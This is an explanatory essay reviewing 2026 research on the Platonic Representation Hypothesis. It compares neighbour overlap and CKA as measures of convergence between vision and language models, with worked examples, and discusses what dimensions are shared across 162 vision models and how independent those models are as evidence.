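Huh and colleagues' best-known evidence came from pairing vision models with language models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with 204 such pairs. They gave 1,024 images to each vision model and the images' captions to each language model. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. More capable language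 models shared more neighbours with the vision models, as Huh and colleagues had reported.

Only two of the five families of vision models in the experiment had learned from images alone. Two others had learned from captions and one from labels, so the experiment wasn't a test of learning without labels. People wrote both the captions and the text that the language models had learned from, so some of the agreement may come from human categories in the words.

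The result also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding only "a very weak trend" with a second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Much of the later dispute is about why the two measures produce different results.

### Two measures on five items

As an invented example, suppose two models each represent each of five items by a single number, which we can picture as a position on a line.

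| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 9 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 12 |

Neighbour overlap is the average share of an item's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Here we count one neighbour per item. In both models, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the dog's is the cat, the horse's is the dog, and the car and truck are nearest to each other. The overlap is therefore 1, the highest possible value.

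CKA uses the similarities between all pairs of items, as representational similarity analysis does. When each item has only one number, it reduces to a squared correlation:

CKA = (Σ a_i b_i)² / (Σ a_i² · Σ b_i²)

Here a_i and b_i are an item's positions in the two models, measured from each model's average. In table order, these are −5, −4, −2, 5 and 6 for model A, and 1, 0, −8, 3 and 4 for model B. The products add up to 50, and the squares add up to 106 for model A and 90 for model B, so CKA is 2,500/9,540, or 0.26. A score of 1 would mean the arrangements were identical apart from their scale, position and direction.

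If we shuffled the names in model B, each item would have a one-in-four chance of keeping its nearest neighbour, and CKA would also average 0.25. So the models agree perfectly by one measure and barely better than chance by the other.

The two models also produce different categories. Dividing each line into two clusters separates animals from vehicles in model A, but the horse from everything else in model B. With two neighbours per item, the overlap falls to 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. Models can thus share the closest pairs but differ in how those pairs combine into broader groups. Huh and colleagues' experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, or about 1%, so the overlap it found is mainly evidence about small groups.

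### Correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which a similarity score can rise without real agreement. One is width, the number of values in a representation. Suppose our two models each had four dimensions and placed the five items at equal distances from one another. CKA would be 1 however we paired the items, although neither model would have any categories. Wide networks come closer to this even spacing when the items are few, and some in the experiment had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

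Network depth can also raise similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, while networks with 24 and 48 layers give 1,152, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

To calibrate a score, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that images no longer go with their own captions, and again take the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times and find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

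(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29.

Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the capability of the language models from 0.86 to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues conclude that the growth in global similarity largely disappears. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

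### Is global agreement really absent?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, but the best score may come from a different pair.

Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model has a best score of 0.5, but one of its other layers spreads items so evenly that the threshold is 0.4, which gives a calibrated score of 0.17. If its best-scoring layer had a chance level of 0.1, calibrating that layer alone would give 0.44, and agreement would rise with size.

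Something like this happened with LLaMA, one of the three families of language models. Calibrating the maximum changed the CKA trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend across language models kept its direction. They take this to show only that global convergence is still an open question. That seems right, since a correlation of 0.45 after calibration isn't clear evidence that there is no trend.

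Neighbour overlap is also hard to interpret. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models fell sharply when they used a much larger set of items, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the size of the set. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but only 0.001% of a million. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests. The two views are compatible for categories, because two models may both group dog photographs together but differ in which of those photographs they place closest to each other.

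*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the contrast between local and global. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, You, Jang and colleagues used a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability.

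They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the models:

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, put on a common scale, and τ sets the tolerance. With strict tolerances, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items go together, but much less on the distances between them. However, their strictest settings heavily penalize even modest differences. With τ at 0.01, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than 0.0001.

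The spanning tree may also capture less global structure than it appears to. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the five-item example, model A's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, car to truck, and horse to car. Model B's tree has the same first three links, but connects the cat to a vehicle instead of the horse. The overlap is 0.75, and all of it comes from links between nearest neighbours, even though the models' broad categories differ. In real pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were between nearest neighbours. The remaining agreement was above chance, but they didn't establish that it grew with model size.

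One plausible reason why models might share neighbours but not distances is that different training tasks stretch distances differently. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, learners trained on two contrastive tasks rank distances in the same order, but a squared distance D in one becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant. With t at 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Each item keeps the same neighbours, but the large distances become almost equal. Experiments with ordinary trained networks contradicted several of the theory's other predictions, so this may be only part of the reason.

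Bangachev and colleagues suggest instead that models agree on which attributes each thing has but weight those attributes differently. A cat and a dog share so many attributes that they end up close together under almost any weights, while the distance from a cat to a truck depends heavily on the weights. In support, they found that the features sparse autoencoders extract from two models often match better than the original representations do. This is close to Wentworth's argument that a natural category should survive a change of features. But the agreement was greater for common words than for rare ones, so it depends on how often people mention a thing.

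### Agreement between untrained models

Models can also have similar representations before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. Language models have similar architectures, so even random ones transform the same sentences in similar ways. The size of the gap is uncertain, because CKA was uncalibrated and the trained models averaged between 0.83 and 0.90 on particular groups of problems. Even so, a high CKA between trained models is not enough to show that training made them alike.

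The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although mathematics was an exception. We would expect the opposite if the models agreed because they all represented the same reality accurately.

Landau and Keren (2026) also raise a philosophical objection. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, they argue that matching patterns of similarity don't establish what the patterns represent. If a horse in poor light produces the same activity as a dog, we need to explain why that activity represents dogs, rather than dogs and badly lit horses. Two models that both group fish by the blue of the water would agree, but their agreement wouldn't show whether either had a category of fish. Landau and Keren think that what the activity represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

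Models may share information that they barely use to choose their answers. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the information that the probe used, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed.

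### What 162 vision models share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke the models' representations into parts and checked which parts recur, because a similarity score doesn't identify what two models have in common. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and calculated the similarity between each model's final representations of every pair of photographs.

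They then looked for 50 dimensions that would reproduce each model's table of similarities. Every photograph has a loading of zero or more on each dimension. Multiplying two photographs' loadings on each dimension and adding the results gives approximately their similarity. Suppose one dimension has high loadings for animals and another for brown things. A dog has loadings of 0.8 and 0.3, a horse 0.7 and 0.4, and a wooden chair 0 and 0.9. The dog's similarity to the horse is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68, and its similarity to the chair is 0.27. The method uses no category labels, so a dimension for animals appears only if it helps to explain the similarities.

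The 162 models had 50 dimensions each, or 8,100 in all. For every two models, a program paired the dimensions one to one so that their loadings matched as closely as possible. The researchers subtracted the match expected by chance and averaged each dimension's score over the other 161 models. A score of 1 would mean that every other model had exactly the same dimension. The highest score was 0.54. Two analyses of the same model typically matched at only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached about 64% of the practical maximum.

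People then judged 1,059 representative dimensions. For each one, they looked at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings and decided whether these shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. They saw a common concept in 80% of the most shared dimensions, sometimes together with a common appearance. One widely shared dimension grouped dishes of food, and another grouped plants, which were mostly green. A less widely shared one grouped round objects such as dials and wheels.

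The raters often disagreed with one another, but two checks that didn't rely on them gave the same result. First, a language model's representations of the objects' names predicted the loadings of widely shared dimensions better than those of unshared ones, while simple image statistics, such as colour and contrast, showed no such difference. Second, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between kinds of object in the most shared tenth of the dimensions, whereas 71% was between photographs of the same kind in the least shared tenth.

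The concepts that models share are therefore mostly human ones, as human-compatibility requires. They also tend to be broad, because the method has only fifty dimensions for 1,854 kinds of object and so favours groups like food over groups like spoons. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't properly represent several levels of a hierarchy.

The shared dimensions also predict human judgments better. The researchers split each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half, and used each half to predict which of three objects people would call the odd one out. The more shared half was right 42% of the time and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The more shared half also better predicted activity in the part of macaques' visual cortex that responds to objects.

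But removing a widely shared dimension damaged a model's table of similarities no more than removing an unshared one did (the correlation between sharing and importance was 0.01). Models that all group food with food also use many groupings that few other models have and that people can't interpret. This could help explain why CKA, which depends on all the similarities, shows weaker agreement than a search for matching parts.

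Models also agreed more in their early layers than in their late ones. Dimensions in the early layers scored 0.377 on average, compared with 0.196 at the end, although the researchers calculated each score against a different set of dimensions. People saw a concept without a common appearance in only 3% of the early dimensions. Much of what vision models share is therefore not a category.

### Why pixels score so low

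Mahner and colleagues also scored several sources of dimensions that had learned nothing.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

In Mahner and colleagues' study, which used single photographs, pixels did no better than noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that raw pixels reflect some of the human hierarchy, but they averaged all the photographs in each category before comparing categories, so the two results are compatible.

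Averaging can make a weak signal look strong. Suppose the category accounts for 4% of the variation in how blue a photograph is, and everything else, such as the weather and the background, accounts for 96%. If we average 100 photographs per category, the 96 shrinks to 0.96 while the 4 stays the same. The category now accounts for 4/4.96, or 81%, of the variation between averages. For a learner that sees one photograph at a time, the category still accounts for only 4%.

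The tests also set different standards. Many slight differences in colour and layout can add up to the broad similarities that Nguyen and colleagues measured. Pixels score well on Mahner and colleagues' test only if a single pixel dimension matches a single dimension of a trained model across thousands of photographs. The low score means that the models' shared dimensions aren't simply the strongest patterns in the pixels, though pixels may still contain information about categories.

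The last row of the table resembles Usama and Chang's result. Untrained networks matched one another slightly better than trained ones did, but on different dimensions. The dimensions that untrained networks shared were much worse at predicting human judgments (35.2% correct on average, compared with 43.8% for trained models) and activity in macaques' brains. Training therefore replaces one set of shared dimensions with another that is closer to ours. Since trained models agree no more than untrained ones, the evidence for convergence on human categories comes from what they agree about.

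### How much the training task matters

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains why some models have more widely shared dimensions than others. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its average score, and architecture had no significant effect. Their evidence on training tasks is less clear. It comes from three comparisons, each between models trained on the same photographs.

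| Models | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 networks trained on one task each | The task, from removing noise to recognising objects | Recognising objects or scenes gave the most shared dimensions |
| 10 self-supervised networks | Contrastive task or another kind | Contrastive tasks scored higher, but not significantly |
| 9 networks trained on captioned photographs | Images alone, captions, or both | Matching captions scored lowest, but not significantly |

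In the first comparison, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the differences between networks. The other two included so few models that even a large effect could have been statistically insignificant, so they can't show that the task is unimportant. The third does provide some evidence against the idea that language creates the agreement, because the models trained on images alone didn't have fewer shared dimensions than those trained with captions.

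The study doesn't compare label-trained with label-free models overall, though that comparison would be the most useful for our question. It lists only 21 of the 162 models as self-supervised, so "shared" mostly means shared with networks trained to name things, which we would expect to agree about human concepts. Researchers could recalculate the scores using only the self-supervised models. If the most shared dimensions were still food and plants, labels couldn't explain the agreement.

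The training data mattered when it was narrow. Four versions of Konkle and Alvarez's label-free model, identical except for their training photographs, scored 0.106 with ImageNet, 0.102 with another varied collection of objects, 0.086 with scenes and 0.056 with faces, which is barely above the score for untrained networks. This shows that the agreement depends on models having been trained on roughly the same range of things. It doesn't count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a model trained only on faces wouldn't be expected to develop a dimension for food.

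### How independent are the models?

Agreement among 162 models sounds like a great deal of evidence. How much it really is depends on how independent the models are, just as ten newspapers that print the same agency report count as one source. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives a rough idea. If any two models' departures from the truth have a correlation of r, then n models are worth about

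n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.1, 162 models are worth about nine. With r at 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody knows the true value of r for vision models, but there are several reasons to think it is high.

More than half of the models were trained on ImageNet or the larger collection it comes from, and many of the others on captioned web photographs. Overlap in datasets and tasks is one cause of convergence, according to research cited by Usama and Chang. Developers also borrow one another's methods and keep the designs that do well on a few standard tests, which usually involve recognising things people have names for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased towards tasks humans find useful.

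The test photographs also favour human concepts, since each shows an object with a common name. If the researchers had used photographs of bark, clouds and gravel, the most widely shared dimensions might have been textures.

Mahner and colleagues found that the agreement isn't limited to models with similar architectures and doesn't require neatly framed test pictures. The ranking of models stayed much the same when they scored each model only against models with a different type of architecture (a correlation of 0.83), and when they used photographs of objects in cluttered rooms and at odd angles (0.81). But neither check varied the data the models had learned from.

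They also examined nine of the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had trained to match human judgments. In eight of the nine, this training made the dimensions more widely shared with other models, and the average score rose from 0.203 to 0.258. The other models' concepts must therefore already have partly resembled human ones. This resemblance might arise because people and models have both learned the structure of the world, or because people chose the models' training data. Kulveit's convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts the same result.

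More independent learners would help separate these explanations. The headcam networks are one option, because nobody selected their training images by category. Researchers could check whether dimensions for food, plants and animals recur in networks trained on different children's videos, with both contrastive and non-contrastive tasks.

Infants are even more independent, because they have never seen ImageNet and don't learn by the same procedure. Researchers could split the models' dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half, as Mahner and colleagues did for macaques, and use new pictures, chosen without reference to adult brains, to test which half better matches the visual cortex of two-month-olds. If the more shared half matched better even after controlling for simple visual features, it would be much less likely that the models share these dimensions because of human choices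 in their training data.
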